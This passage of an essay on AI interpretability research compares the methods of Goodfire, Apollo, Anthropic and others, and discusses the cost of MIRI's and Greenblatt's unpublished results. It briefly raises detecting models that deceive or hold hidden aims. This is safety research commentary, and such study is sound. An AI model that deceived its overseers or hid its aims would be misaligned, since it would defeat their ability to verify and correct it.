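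Goodfire is therefore pursuing the same question as Apollo, with much the same standard. Its project also draws on Redwood's work, because Apollo's researchers had adapted an idea from causal scrubbing. Braun and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one must first accept that large networks contain distinct mechanisms. If Greenblatt was right that a model's behavior is mostly a heap of small rules and corrections, a complete list of the pieces might be accurate but too long for anyone to understand.

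Anthropic's researchers have mostly taken another approach, training simpler components called transcoders to imitate parts of a model and then studying the imitation. Researchers have learned a good deal from this about what models represent internally. Braun and colleagues object that a transcoder computes its output differently from the original network, so it is hard to tell which parameters are responsible or to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. They report that, on their small model, their own pieces gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of pieces in use. This was their own evaluation of their method, which has not yet been tested on the much larger models on which Anthropic has used transcoders.

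Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has replaced the original goal with more modest ones. That may well be the better use of its time, since Redwood concluded that simpler methods could solve most specific safety problems. But a tool that usually helps detect deception does not establish that a model has no hidden aims, which is the assurance that first attracted Redwood and Apollo to the subject. The search for full explanations now depends largely on a small group at one company that has to satisfy its investors.

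### What was lost with unpublished results

When research goes largely unpublished, as Greenblatt's study of "is" and "was" did, later researchers can lose a useful comparison. Goodfire's four-layer model contains a mechanism for a different but closely related behavior, detecting "it" followed by a form of the verb "to be". If Greenblatt's rules were available, someone could check whether the new method recovers them, and whether the tidy pieces it finds leave out the corrections he thought were important.

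MIRI's second research program is a bigger loss because anyone who now tries to replace gradient descent will not know which ideas MIRI tried or where they failed. The fear of speeding up dangerous AI may have been a good reason to withhold the parts that worked, but it is a weaker reason to withhold everything about the failed approaches. Still, a list of failures can also help a competitor.

A write-up can be worth the effort even if few people read it. Suppose it takes $50,000 of staff time and has a 5 percent chance of saving another group $2 million. The expected saving is

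0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000,

twice the cost. In practice the chance may be low, since Ought and Redwood published a lot and later researchers made little use of it.

Findings were best preserved when the researchers moved to a new organization and continued the work there, as they did at Goodfire and Resolution. These examples may exaggerate the effect, because people are more likely to continue research that is going well. But people who worked on a project also remember its unpublished failures and can recognize when a colleague is about to repeat one. Resolution, where two of the researchers who left MIRI will work, plans to publish openly and quickly by default after checking whether a result could be misused, which is nearly the opposite of the policy MIRI adopted in 2018.
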